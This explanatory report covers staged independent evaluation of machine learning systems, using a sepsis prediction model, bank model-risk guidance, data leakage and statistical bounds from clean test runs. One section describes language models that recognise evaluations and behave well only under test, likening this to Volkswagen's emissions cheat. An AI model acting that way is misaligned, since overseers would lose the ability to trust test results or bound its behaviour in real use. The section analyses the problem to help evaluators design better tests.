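# Staged independent evaluation of machine learning systems

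## What is evaluated, who evaluates it, and what a stage is

Staged independent evaluation is a way of deciding whether a system is fit for use. People who did not build the system examine it in a set order of steps, and after each step someone with the power to refuse decides whether it may continue. NASA reviews its spacecraft projects this way, as some hospitals do with software that predicts illness. Machine learning as a whole has no settled practice yet, though pressure for one is growing. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* said that no standards govern how they work with the companies or what their reports contain. The pledge therefore leaves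 many questions unanswered, including whether the evaluator examines the bare model or the product people use, and whether anyone has to act on the result.

Machine learning also makes systems harder to examine. Part of a learned system's behaviour comes from numbers that a training procedure fits to data, not from rules that programmers wrote, as they would for a payroll program.

### A hospital and a sepsis model

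A hypothetical case illustrates the terms. A vendor offers a hospital a model that estimates each ward patient's chance of developing sepsis within the next six hours. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model's inputs, taken from the electronic record, are age, temperature, heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory results, and a yes/no field called "antibiotic ordered". That field changes to "yes" when a doctor places the order, which doctors at this hospital do only after they suspect sepsis. The vendor reports excellent accuracy in its brochure, and the hospital has to decide whether to buy the model.

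The case has a real counterpart in the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with Epic's medical-records software and is among the most widely used sepsis models in American hospitals. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined its performance at the University of Michigan's hospital and is the source of several details below.

### What people write and what training produces

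In its simplest form the invented model is two lines of arithmetic:

z = w₀ + w₁ × temperature + w₂ × heart rate + … + wₖ × (antibiotic ordered)

risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The second line squeezes z into a number between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this logistic regression, and the Epic model is a variety of it. A programmer writes the formula and picks the inputs, and training sets the weights (the w's). The training code reads thousands of old admissions and labels each hour by whether sepsis set in within six hours. It starts from arbitrary weights, computes the risks, compares them with the labels, and shifts the weights a little to reduce the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. If most of the past patients with an antibiotic order went on to develop sepsis, wₖ will tend to be large, even though no one at the vendor decided that it should be. In large language models, too,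 programmers write the formula and training sets the weights, but there are billions of weights and nobody could work through the formula by hand.

| Part | Where it comes from | In the sepsis example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Clinicians and machines record it; people select and label it | Old admissions, each with a note of whether and when sepsis began |
| Training code | People write it | Reads the records, defines what counts as an error, adjusts the weights |
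| Weights | Training produces them | Among others, the multiplier on "antibiotic ordered" |
| Inference code | People write it | Applies the formula to today's patients |
| Evaluation code | People write it | Picks the test patients and hours, computes the accuracy in the brochure |
| Product and people | People design, configure and staff it | The alert threshold, the screen, the nurse who responds |

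Published inventories are more detailed than this. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for rating how completely a developer has released a model, has 17 components. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists evaluation code, evaluation data and evaluation results as separate items in its overview of these components, so an evaluator who asks a vendor for "the tests" may get any one of the three.

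Data does not fit neatly into the table, because people neither write it as they write code nor get it from training. The Open Source Initiative, in its definition of open-source AI, asks developers for the complete source code but only for a description of the training data, detailed enough that a skilled person could build "a substantially equivalent system". People's choices still shape the data, including the easily overlooked choice of label, which is the event the model learns to predict. The developers of the Epic model set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A model trained on that label learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do.

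Evaluation code also contains choices that can greatly change the headline number. Kamran and colleagues scored the Epic model on 77,582 hospital stays, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. Their main measure was the AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The model reached 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when they also excluded every score that came after the first sign of doctors acting (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test).

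The weights were the same all three times. Some of the fall may reflect how little data is recorded so early in a stay, and the study includes further analyses meant to adjust for that. Its corresponding author, Jenna Wiens, also suspected that some of the data the model relies on encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinicians' belief that the patient has sepsis, as she explained in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

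Evaluations of "the model" tend to leave out the last row of the table. At Michigan, a score of six or more out of 100 triggers an alert. The hospital's operations committee chose six from the range of five to eight that Epic suggests. When Kamran and colleagues counted every score up to discharge, that threshold caught 79% of sepsis cases, and about one in six flagged stays involved sepsis. A different committee could choose eight and get a different balance of missed cases and false alarms from the same weights.

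An evaluation has to specify which object it covers: a model before release, a product built on it, the product in one particular setting, or the system once people are using it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which concerns proposed licensed bodies for checking AI systems, argues that a finding about one of these should not transfer automatically to another setting, workflow or group of users. Similarly, the hospital system UW Health's guiding principles, described in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, call for validating predictive models on its own data, including models from outside vendors. The system in use is what matters to patients, but it is harder to measure than the model alone. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step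 outward from the model adds more sources of variance.

### Who takes part

An evaluation involves four roles, and one organisation often fills several of them. The developer builds the system. The evaluating team reviews the design or runs the tests, and writes the findings. A review board, whose members took no part in that work, judges whether the findings justify continuing. A decision-maker chooses whether to release the system or, in the hospital's case, whether to buy it.

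NASA separates these roles more carefully than most organizations do. Under its *SRB Handbook*, a project team does the engineering, and a Standing Review Board, with members from outside the project's chain of management, assesses it. The board may make recommendations, but it may not impose requirements on the project or make decisions for it. That power belongs to an official called the Decision Authority, who signs a memorandum if the project may proceed. Two of the roles still overlap, because the board both conducts the independent review and judges the project's readiness.

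Research ethics boards can do more than advise. The board at UMBC, a public university in Maryland, may disapprove a research proposal that fails one or more of its approval criteria (UMBC, 2025). "Review board" can therefore mean an advisory body or one that can reject proposals, and a hospital setting one up would have to choose between them.

AI companies usually combine the roles. They test their own models, sometimes bring in outsiders as well, and go through rounds of tests and fixes before deciding themselves whether to release. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration acknowledges in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that a company's own assessors benefit from their access to the relevant material, but warns that they may be more forgiving than outsiders. It wants auditors to ask, among other things, whether a "sufficiently empowered decisionmaker not directly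 involved in the system's development or operation" has reviewed the system internally. Such a person can work for the company and still be separate from the people who built the system. How separate they need to be depends on the kind of independence meant.

Evaluation consists of design review, empirical testing and sign-off. In a design review, people judge a system's purpose, data, method and safeguards from documents, code and interviews, without relying on new test results. The review can draw on a source-code audit, in which someone who did not write the programs reads them systematically. In empirical testing, evaluators run the system and measure what it does. A sign-off is a recorded decision, by someone with authority to refuse, that the system may proceed. It produces no new knowledge about the system, and it can be given after very little testing or withheld despite thorough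 testing. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for clinicians, makes the same distinction between validation, which determines what a model's output can legitimately support, and governance, which determines who may authorise, pause or withdraw the model.

### What makes an evaluation staged

An evaluation can do all of these things without being staged. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a prototype opinion letter in which an independent team gives separate ratings, from 1 to 4, to a system's problem formulation, data, statistical modelling, testing and deployment. (A 1 means the team did not get enough access to judge.) But such a letter can arrive when the system is already in use, and a low rating does not by itself block any step in development or deployment.

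In this report, a stage is a bounded piece of evaluation work with a fixed place in an order and criteria for starting and finishing it. Stages are separated by gates, which a system may pass only if it meets stated criteria. NASA's systems engineering rulebook, *NPR 7123.1D*, provides an example. A review takes place when the project has met the entrance criteria, regardless of the schedule. The preliminary and critical design reviews come before the system integration review, at which the first verification results are due. A review is complete only when the board has distributed its report, the parties have agreed on a plan for the shortcomings it identified, and the Decision Authority has signed.

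Evaluators of large AI models rarely work this way. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release. NPR reported that SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment and ended up with four, although the voluntary standard behind its disclosure says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The release date, rather than any criterion for finishing, seems to have set the length of that stage.

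*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) proposes three concrete gates for a software tool that helps security analysts. Gate 0 lets an offline prototype go to review once its architecture, the limits on its data, the inputs to its threat model and a package for reproducing the work exist. Gate 1 opens a pilot in shadow mode, in which the tool runs alongside the analysts with read-only access. This gate requires trained analysts, monitoring and success criteria for the pilot. Gate 2 admits the tool to controlled production and requires the pilot's outcomes and a written acceptance of the remaining risk. The paper also lists conditions that stop the process, such as missing audit logs or no way to roll the tool back.

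Duke University's health system uses staged evaluation for clinical models. A committee evaluates them at checkpoints from development or procurement through monitoring in use, according to Duke Health's *AI Evaluation & Governance (E&G) Program*. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes one phase that tests a model on past records and a later one, called silent evaluation, that runs it prospectively. The scheme had covered 52 models by the time Duke's staff published an account of it, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*.

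A gate can allow decisions between approval and rejection. *AEGIS*, a framework for medical models that change after approval, has four possible decisions (approve, approve with conditions, send to clinical review, reject), and an exercise with a sepsis model produced all four. It compares performance figures with preset thresholds to reach a decision, whereas Duke relies on a committee. Preset thresholds keep fatigue and persuasive vendors from influencing the decision, but they allow a model to be refused only for faults that show up in the figures.

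With either method, a refusal must be able to change what happens next. If the hospital has signed a three-year contract before its committee meets, the meeting is not a gate, even if it is called one.

### What the hospital needs to find out

Nobody at the hospital knows yet that the field "antibiotic ordered" may be leakage. Leakage is information in the training or test data that inflates test scores but will not be available when the prediction would be useful.

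Suppose the first evaluator is a design reviewer, who gets the list of inputs, a description of the training data and an afternoon with the vendor's engineers. The field is on the list, but the reviewer might overlook it among the other inputs and not ask at what hour it is filled in. A tester can run the working model on last year's patients and obtain a score, but may not know whether that score is a reason to distrust the model or to recommend it, or which hours to leave out. A code auditor can find the line in the training code that loads the field and follow it into the formula. That may not reveal much about how the finished model will treat a feverish patient whose doctor has not yet ordered anything.

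If the reviewer, tester or auditor does notice, they can write a finding, but the vendor can reply that the overall accuracy is excellent, which is true by its own measure. Someone has to weigh the finding against that reply. That could be the evaluating team, a separate board that must approve the design before testing starts and the test results before the hospital pays, or the executive who wants the system running by winter. Which of them should be able to stop the purchase?

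## Design review and empirical testing: what each can and cannot show

The hospital has to decide how to organise the evaluators' work before it settles who may stop the purchase. It could give one team both the vendor's documents and the working model and ask for a single report. The case for two separate stages has three premises: some flaws are visible in a system's design but do not lower its test scores, others appear only when someone runs the system, and a team that sees good scores first will review the design too leniently.

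If design review can miss flaws that testing would find, and testing can miss flaws that design review would find, the hospital needs both. That alone doesn't justify two stages, because one team could do both in the same week. The argument for separate stages therefore depends heavily on the claim about leniency, unless there is another reason to review the design first.

### How bank regulators draw the line

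American bank regulators made a similar distinction in 2011. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold against losses, so a bad model can cost them a great deal. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on checking such models. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, divides validation into an evaluation of conceptual soundness, an outcomes analysis, and monitoring while the model is in use.

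Reviewers evaluate conceptual soundness by judging the quality of a model's design and construction. They examine why the developers chose their methods and variables, compare those choices with alternatives, and check whether the data represent the bank's own customers. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses a period that was not used in development and matches the length of the forecast. Back-testing a model that predicts default within a year therefore requires at least a year of outcomes. The regulators added that good results on a holdout sample (data that the developers set aside when they fitted the model) are no substitute for back-testing. A holdout sample usually comes from the same years as the rest of the data, so a model fitted during a boom can pass on it and still fail in a recession.

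These categories only partly match design review and empirical testing. Under the 2011 guidance, people who assess conceptual soundness also look at the developers' test results and run more tests if needed, so they know the scores when they assess the design. If they find significant deficiencies, under the guidance the bank should not use the model until it has resolved them, except under very tight constraints, and should reject the model if the deficiencies are too severe to fix.

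In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text with a shorter one, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps all three parts of validation but is less demanding. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares the two versions, and several of the differences affect how a bank would examine a learned system.

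| | 2011 (SR 11-7) | 2026 (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | Those with $1 billion or more in assets, according to Orrick | Those with over $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only "complex" ones; simple arithmetic and fixed rules do not count |
| Who validates | Generally people with no part in building or using the model and no stake in the verdict | Rigour of the review matters, not organisational structure |
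| How often | A review of each model at least once a year | Depends on the model and how the bank uses it |
| Checks on computer code | Part of ongoing monitoring | Orrick found that the detailed discussion had gone |

A bank that ignores the new guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

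The agencies also now accept that, in a conceptual review of some models, it may be more practical to measure which inputs drive the output, or to benchmark the model against others, than to evaluate its theory. This is realistic for a system with thousands of inputs, because no theory predicts what its weights should be. But it turns part of the design review into another kind of test. Benchmarking can also mislead, since two models trained on similar data can agree because they share a mistake. The 2011 guidance warned against being too reassured by a close match with a benchmark.

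A footnote to SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a logistic regression that scores loan applications but not a language model that answers customers and moves their money. The agencies expect banks to apply their general risk management to whatever the guidance leaves out. They promised to ask for information about how banks use AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). By June, examiners were already asking banks about their AI use in routine examinations, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

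The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners named after the federal government's current term for AI. It imposes no new requirements on banks. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), another law firm's summary, the OCC suggests that more consequential uses may warrant more independent validation and that a bank describe what a system may and may not do in testable terms. The framework groups testing and independent review under "assurance", according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, and does not make design review and testing separate stages.

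In one of the OCC's examples, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A reviewer would learn this by checking what each system is permitted to do, not from accuracy scores.

### Flaws that good scores hide

Leakage is the best-documented kind of flaw that leaves test scores looking good, and it often causes the good scores. Suppose a researcher has blood samples from 50 people, half of them ill, and measures 10,000 genes in each. She picks the 20 genes that best separate the ill from the healthy, then divides the people into a training group and a test group. Because she used the test group's data to choose the genes, a model trained on those genes will do well on the test group even if none of them has anything to do with the illness.

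Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, tried to find out how common such errors are in published science. They gathered 20 reviews in which specialists had examined the use of machine learning in their own fields. The reviews covered 17 fields and found errors in 329 papers. One radiology review found problems in all 62 papers it examined, and one in clinical epidemiology found them in 48 of 71. The published version, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, reports a total of 294 papers and sorts leakage into eight types. Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

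These counts show that leakage gets past authors and peer reviewers in many different fields. They are not a rate for science as a whole, because specialists tend to review a literature when they already suspect trouble, and for many of the fields the survey gives no number of papers examined.

Kapoor and Narayanan then looked closely at civil war prediction, where researchers believed that complex machine learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old method. They found errors in 4 of the 12 papers they checked. Every paper that claimed complex models did better failed to hold up because of leakage. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

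Some of the errors came from imputation, which means filling gaps in a dataset with estimates made from the rest of it. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, a case study of the same four papers, reports that one imputed the training and test data together and two others incorrectly reused an imputed dataset. Estimates made this way can carry information between the training and test data, so the model is no longer tested on data that are new to it.

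This supports the premise that scores can hide flaws, but it also points to a limit of design review. Kapoor and Narayanan report that nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers. A reviewer who receives only a polished description of a method will often miss leakage, because it comes from the order of two operations or the origin of one column, and the description leaves those details out.

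Their remedy is a "model info sheet", on which researchers must address each type of leakage explicitly. They argue that the sheets would have let someone detect the leakage in every one of the civil-war papers. That is plausible, but they already knew where the errors were when they made this claim. It is unclear whether an ordinary reviewer would notice a wrong answer on a completed sheet. For a hospital, a design review should start from specific questions about how the vendor handled the data, which the vendor's own description of the model will rarely answer.

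Real outcomes can also fail to reveal design flaws, at least for a while. In the 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC noted that estimates of risk can become too optimistic when the economy is doing well. A credit model that ignores unemployment may look excellent for years because unemployment hardly changes, but a reviewer can see immediately that the variable is missing.

### What only a run can reveal

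The opposite premise, that some flaws appear only in testing, is easier to defend for a learned system than for most other engineered systems. The documents describe how the vendor produced the weights, but not how the model will respond to a patient with a normal temperature and a heart rate of 130.

A reviewer who had only the designs of the civil-war prediction models would have had good reasons to prefer the complex ones, which can represent interactions between causes that plain logistic regression misses. Only corrected tests showed that this flexibility barely improved prediction. Similarly, a careful reader might have predicted that the Epic model's AUROC would fall once Kamran and colleagues excluded the later scores, but not by how much.

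In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) give two further reasons to run a system before trusting it. In deep reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the random numbers used to start training can greatly affect how well the trained system performs, so two systems with identical designs may behave quite differently. They also consider problems with real-world data "impossible to anticipate and design for", since a supplier may change a data format without warning, or an event may change how customers behave. They recommend running a model in shadow mode for a time before anyone relies on it.

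### Whether good scores make reviewers lenient

There is much less evidence for the claim about leniency. The most relevant passage in the bank guidance is a warning in the 2011 text that users may wrongly believe a model carries little risk simply because decisions based on it have turned out well for the bank. But this warning concerns people who benefit from the model, not reviewers with no stake in it, and the regulators gave no measurements to support it.

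People judge a decision more kindly when they know that it turned out well, a general tendency psychologists call outcome bias. Software evaluators are unlikely to be immune, but whether this justifies reorganising an evaluation depends on the size of the effect. A slight softening of tone would hardly be reason enough, but it would be worth doing if a reviewer stopped asking about inputs after seeing an AUROC of 0.87.

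The leakage papers cannot show whether impressive results made their peer reviewers less strict. That may have happened, but if reading the papers could not have revealed the errors, even a perfectly strict reviewer would have passed them.

Testing the premise directly would require an experiment. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same flawed design, show only one group an excellent score, and count how many in each group ask when the field "antibiotic ordered" changes. Neither the bank regulators nor Kapoor and Narayanan ran such an experiment, so the premise remains a reasonable guess.

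Hiding scores also has a drawback. A result that is too good suggests a flaw, and an experienced reviewer who sees it may look harder. In the civil-war literature, a reviewer suspicious of the complex models' large advantages would have checked the results that were in fact flawed.

As an inexpensive compromise that does not require a second team, reviewers can record their findings on the design before they see any results, then reopen the design afterwards. This lets them use the results as a clue to flaws in the design, while removing most of the opportunity for good results to make them lenient.

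Reviewing the design first also has two advantages that don't depend on psychology. Testers need to understand the design to decide which hours to score, what counts as a failure and whether to count patients or hours. Testing also uses up data, because patients whose results have guided a redesign can't provide a fresh test of it. A hospital that tests a model with an obvious design flaw therefore uses up some of its best evidence on a version it will reject.

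### What a clean test run proves

Suppose testers run a system 300 times and it never fails. They would like to say how often it might fail in future.

Let p be the unknown chance of failure on each trial. If the trials are independent, which means that the result of one tells you nothing further about the result of another, the chance of no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A high p makes a clean run unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

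(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So the testers can rule out a failure rate above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. This means that if the rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty such test runs would finish without a failure. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%.

For small p the answer is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

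| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |

Three hundred trials without a failure may be enough for a tool that sorts email, but they provide very little evidence about a system whose failures kill people. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses would pass all 300 trials 99.7% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass them all 97% of the time. Testers need far more trials to tell the two apart. Even the 77,582 hospital stays that Kamran and colleagues studied are only about a quarter of the 300,000 trials needed to bound the failure rate at 1 in 100,000.

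A system whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 trials without a failure. To pass three times out of four, it would need a failure rate of about a tenth of that. A single failure also weakens the conclusion that a test can support. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 1% to about 1.6%.

The assumption people most often overlook is that test results are independent. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 short recordings of brain activity from 30 people. These count as only 30 independent units when the question is how a model will perform on new people, because recordings from the same person share whatever is unusual about that person's brain. If the model fails on none of the 30 people, it could still fail on about one in ten new people,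 even though a report of 600 successes would be true. Similarly, a sepsis model that issues a score every few minutes produces a very large number of results from a modest number of patients.

### When the bound stops applying

The calculation also assumes that p stays the same, so the bound applies only under conditions like those in the test.

Suppose the hospital tested its model on 300 adults and then opens a children's ward, which supplies 5% of the patients. The test supports an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate for adults but gives no bound for children, whose normal heart rates are different. If the model fails on every child, the overall failure rate could be 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or nearly 6%. Testing more adults would lower the bound for adults but would not reduce the 5% from children. Baygin and colleagues state in their formal treatment that a test should estimate the average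 loss over the cases the system will handle in use, and that the estimate is meaningful only if the test cases reasonably represent them.

The system itself can also change, as when a vendor updates a language model or an employee rewords the instructions it receives. Some systems also give different answers to the same question. For such reasons, the OCC recognises in its framework that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

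A more troubling case is a system that behaves differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that engineers had deliberately written to recognise laboratory emissions tests and reduce the exhaust gases properly only during them. A large language model could pick up a similar habit in training if developers reward good behaviour in situations that look like tests, and the habit would not be visible in any line of code. Such models sometimes write, while reasoning about a task, that it looks like an evaluation.

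Suppose a model recognises 270 of 300 trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, so the bound on its failure rate in ordinary use is about 10%, not 1%. The testers could not tell this from the results, because they would see 300 successes either way. If the model recognised every trial, the test would provide no bound on its behaviour elsewhere.

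Some tests can still be useful when the model recognises them. A model may recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway, and recognition matters less for a test of whether the model can solve a hard problem than for a test of whether it will misbehave when nobody is watching. Testers can make trials harder to distinguish from real use, for instance by drawing them from records of it, but running more trials of the same recognisable kind would not help.

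The sepsis model does not have this problem, because its formula returns the same risk whenever it receives the same inputs, and none of the inputs indicates whether a tester or a nurse is looking. A design reviewer can establish this in minutes, although no number of trials could prove it.

### Why the designers should not have the test data

Designers can spoil a test without cheating if they use it repeatedly to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a vendor has 20 versions, none better than a coin toss at identifying which patients will develop sepsis, and tries each one on the same 100 patients, half of whom developed it. The versions will average 50 correct answers, but if they err independently, the best will typically get about 59 by luck. The vendor keeps that version and reports 59% accuracy, though it can be expected to get only 50% right on new patients.

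Everyone computed the scores correctly, but the vendor used the same test both to choose the model and to grade that choice. Baygin and colleagues would reserve the word "test" for data that play no role in development. By their standard, any dataset the developers used to pick an input, adjust a setting or decide when to stop training is development data, even if they call it test data.

A larger test set reduces the inflation but does not remove it. With 1,000 patients, the best of the 20 useless versions would typically score about 53%. The inflation grows again if the designers try hundreds of versions, or if they study each error and adjust the model to fix it.

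The safest arrangement is for someone outside the development team to hold the test data and run the model on it. They should tell the designers as little as possible about individual cases, at least until the decision is final. The hospital is well placed to do this because it has its own patient records, which the vendor has probably never seen. If it sends the vendor last year's records to "check compatibility", the vendor will have seen the hospital's best test data.

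Designers could train a better model if they also used the patient data withheld for testing, and for a rare disease there may not be enough patients for both purposes. A small withheld set also gives results with a wide margin of error. When data are scarce, designers can rotate patients between training and testing, but this cannot make up for a dataset that is too small or comes from the wrong kind of patient.

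### Stages in a process that loops

One objection to staged evaluation is that developers don't finish designing a machine learning system before they test it. They train a model, test it, discover that a data column is wrong, change the design and train again, perhaps several times a day. If a committee has to approve the design before the tests, the design it approves could be out of date the same day.

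Lavin and colleagues, some of whom came from spacecraft engineering, designed a process to meet this objection. They adapted NASA's readiness levels, a numbered scale for rating the maturity of a technology, to machine learning. Their version has ten levels, from 0 (an idea on a whiteboard) to 9 (a system in use), with a review at the end of each.

At Level 0 the only reviewer is the head of the research group, who judges whether the mathematics is valid and whether the idea could be new or useful, but may not look at code or full experimental results. At Level 1 the panel consists of fellow researchers, untidy code is acceptable, and the scheme discourages full test coverage. At Level 2 the team writes formal requirements and the steps for checking that it has met them, and it must complete those checks by Level 5. Engineers join the panel at Level 3, and Level 4 introduces real data from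 the intended use. By Level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the system. It reviews each requirement and the evidence for it, and the stage ends with a decision on whether to deploy.

The process lets teams move back to an earlier level, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. A team at Level 2 may find that a method needs more research and go back to do it. Once a system is in use, any change to one of its components must go back at least to Level 7, where engineers integrate the parts and test them together. Developers can loop as often as they like between gates, but each gate review applies only to the version reviewed, so a version they change afterward has not passed it.

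In one example, a team was developing software to help doctors find abnormal tissue in brain images. Early checks on how the system would manage data raised the concern that doctors might start to select the images they found hardest, so that its future data would drift away from the data it had learned from. A score on a fixed set of images would not produce this kind of design finding. The team brought in domain experts early, and their input shaped the checks that followed.

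The example comes from people describing their own method, and it cannot show how the project would have gone without the reviews. The panels are also mostly insiders. At the early levels, the reviewers are colleagues of the people who did the work, so a review can be gated without being independent. Whether a separate board should approve each stage is a further question.

Part of the objection still holds. Someone has to decide which changes are large enough to send a system back. The 2011 bank guidance called for fresh validation after "material" changes, and an impatient vendor will define "material" narrowly. Repeated testing is also burdensome. A product that changes every week cannot undergo 300,000 new trials each time, and reusing the old trials would again let designers learn from the test. The honest choices are to change the product less often, accept a weaker bound, or limit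 what the product can do between tests.

### The sepsis model at each stage

Suppose the hospital now evaluates the sepsis model in two stages. A reviewer starts with the list of inputs and asks the vendor who records each one and when. A nurse or a machine records temperature every few hours, but a doctor enters "antibiotic ordered" after suspecting sepsis, so that input already reflects the doctor's suspicion. The reviewer can write up this finding the same day. By asking further questions, the reviewer may also learn that the vendor split its records by hour instead of by patient, so that the model was trained on a patient's readings from Tuesday morning and tested on the same patient's readings from Tuesday afternoon.

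The reviewer cannot tell how much any of this affects the model's performance. If training gave the antibiotic field a small weight, the model may perform nearly as well as the vendor claims.

The testers can find out, and the reviewer has shown them where to look. They run the model on last year's patients, 100 of whom developed sepsis, and it raises an alert for 85 of those, which matches the brochure. Then they separate the 100 patients by whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics before the alert. The model flags all 80 patients who already had an order, but only 5 of the 20 whom no doctor had begun to treat.

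The model thus catches 85% of cases overall, and 25% of those in which doctors could have learned something new from an alert. The second figure is rough because it is based on only 20 patients, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The testers also set the antibiotic field to "no" for every patient and measure how far the predicted risks fall. They may also find a problem that nobody asked about, such as constant false alarms on the surgical ward, where a fast heartbeat is common after an operation.

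The vendor offers to remove the field and retrain the model. Retraining will change the other weights too, and the model may come to rely on a different input, such as whether someone has taken a blood culture, as it once relied on the antibiotic order. The new version therefore has to go back to the design reviewer. It also has to be tested on new patients, because the vendor has learned a good deal about how the old version did on last year's.

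## Reviewing the test plan before the results are known

The hospital has to decide how to score the vendor's retrained sepsis model before testing it. The old version caught 85% of sepsis cases overall and 25% of the cases in which no doctor had yet ordered antibiotics. Both figures are correct, but the vendor would like the next report to lead with the first, and a sceptical ward doctor would prefer the second. If they argue about this after the new results arrive, each will already know which choice favours their side.

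Reviewers of a test plan check which patients and hours will count, what the model has to beat, and what result would make the hospital refuse it. A review of the system's design covers different questions, such as whether "antibiotic ordered" belongs among the inputs. Both reviews are needed because a sensible model can still be given a useless test. Kamran and colleagues got three very different AUROCs from the same model by changing which scores they counted, and a buyer could not have worked out from the model's design which of the three the vendor's advertised figure would resemble.

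The hospital's test plan could fit on a page. It might cover every adult admitted from January to June, count only alerts that come before the first sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, and commit the hospital to refusing the model if it catches fewer than 40% of cases by then. (The 40% is invented, and another hospital could reasonably pick another figure.)

A reviewer can find fault with this plan before anyone runs the model. The 25% in the last test came from only 20 patients, so it is too imprecise to compare with a threshold of 40%. To get within about ten percentage points either way, the hospital needs roughly 70 such patients, and it may have to wait past June for them. Finding this problem in the plan lets the hospital fix it before the test uses up the patients.

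### Registered reports

Some scientific journals already work this way. Reviewers normally see a study's question, method and result together, after the study is finished. For a registered report, they see the question and method first. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes the format, describes the procedure in its guide *Registered Reports* and counts more than 300 journals that offer it.

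The researchers first submit an introduction, their methods, their proposed analyses and the results of any pilot experiments. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the method could answer it, and they can ask for changes. If the plan satisfies them, the journal gives an "in-principle acceptance", a promise to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. A final decision on the plan takes about nine weeks on average, not counting the time the researchers spend on revisions.

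Then the researchers run the study. They can make only minor changes to the plan, and only with the editor's approval, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), a guide for neuropsychologists.

In the second review, the reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the evidence. They can't reject the paper because a result is surprising or dull, but they can reject it if the study failed a quality check that the plan specified in advance and that doesn't depend on whether the hypothesis is true. A hospital could add a similar check with little effort by running a fake model that assigns risks at random through the same evaluation code as the real model. If the fake model's AUROC is much higher than 0.5, something is wrong with the code.

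### Did the results change?

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

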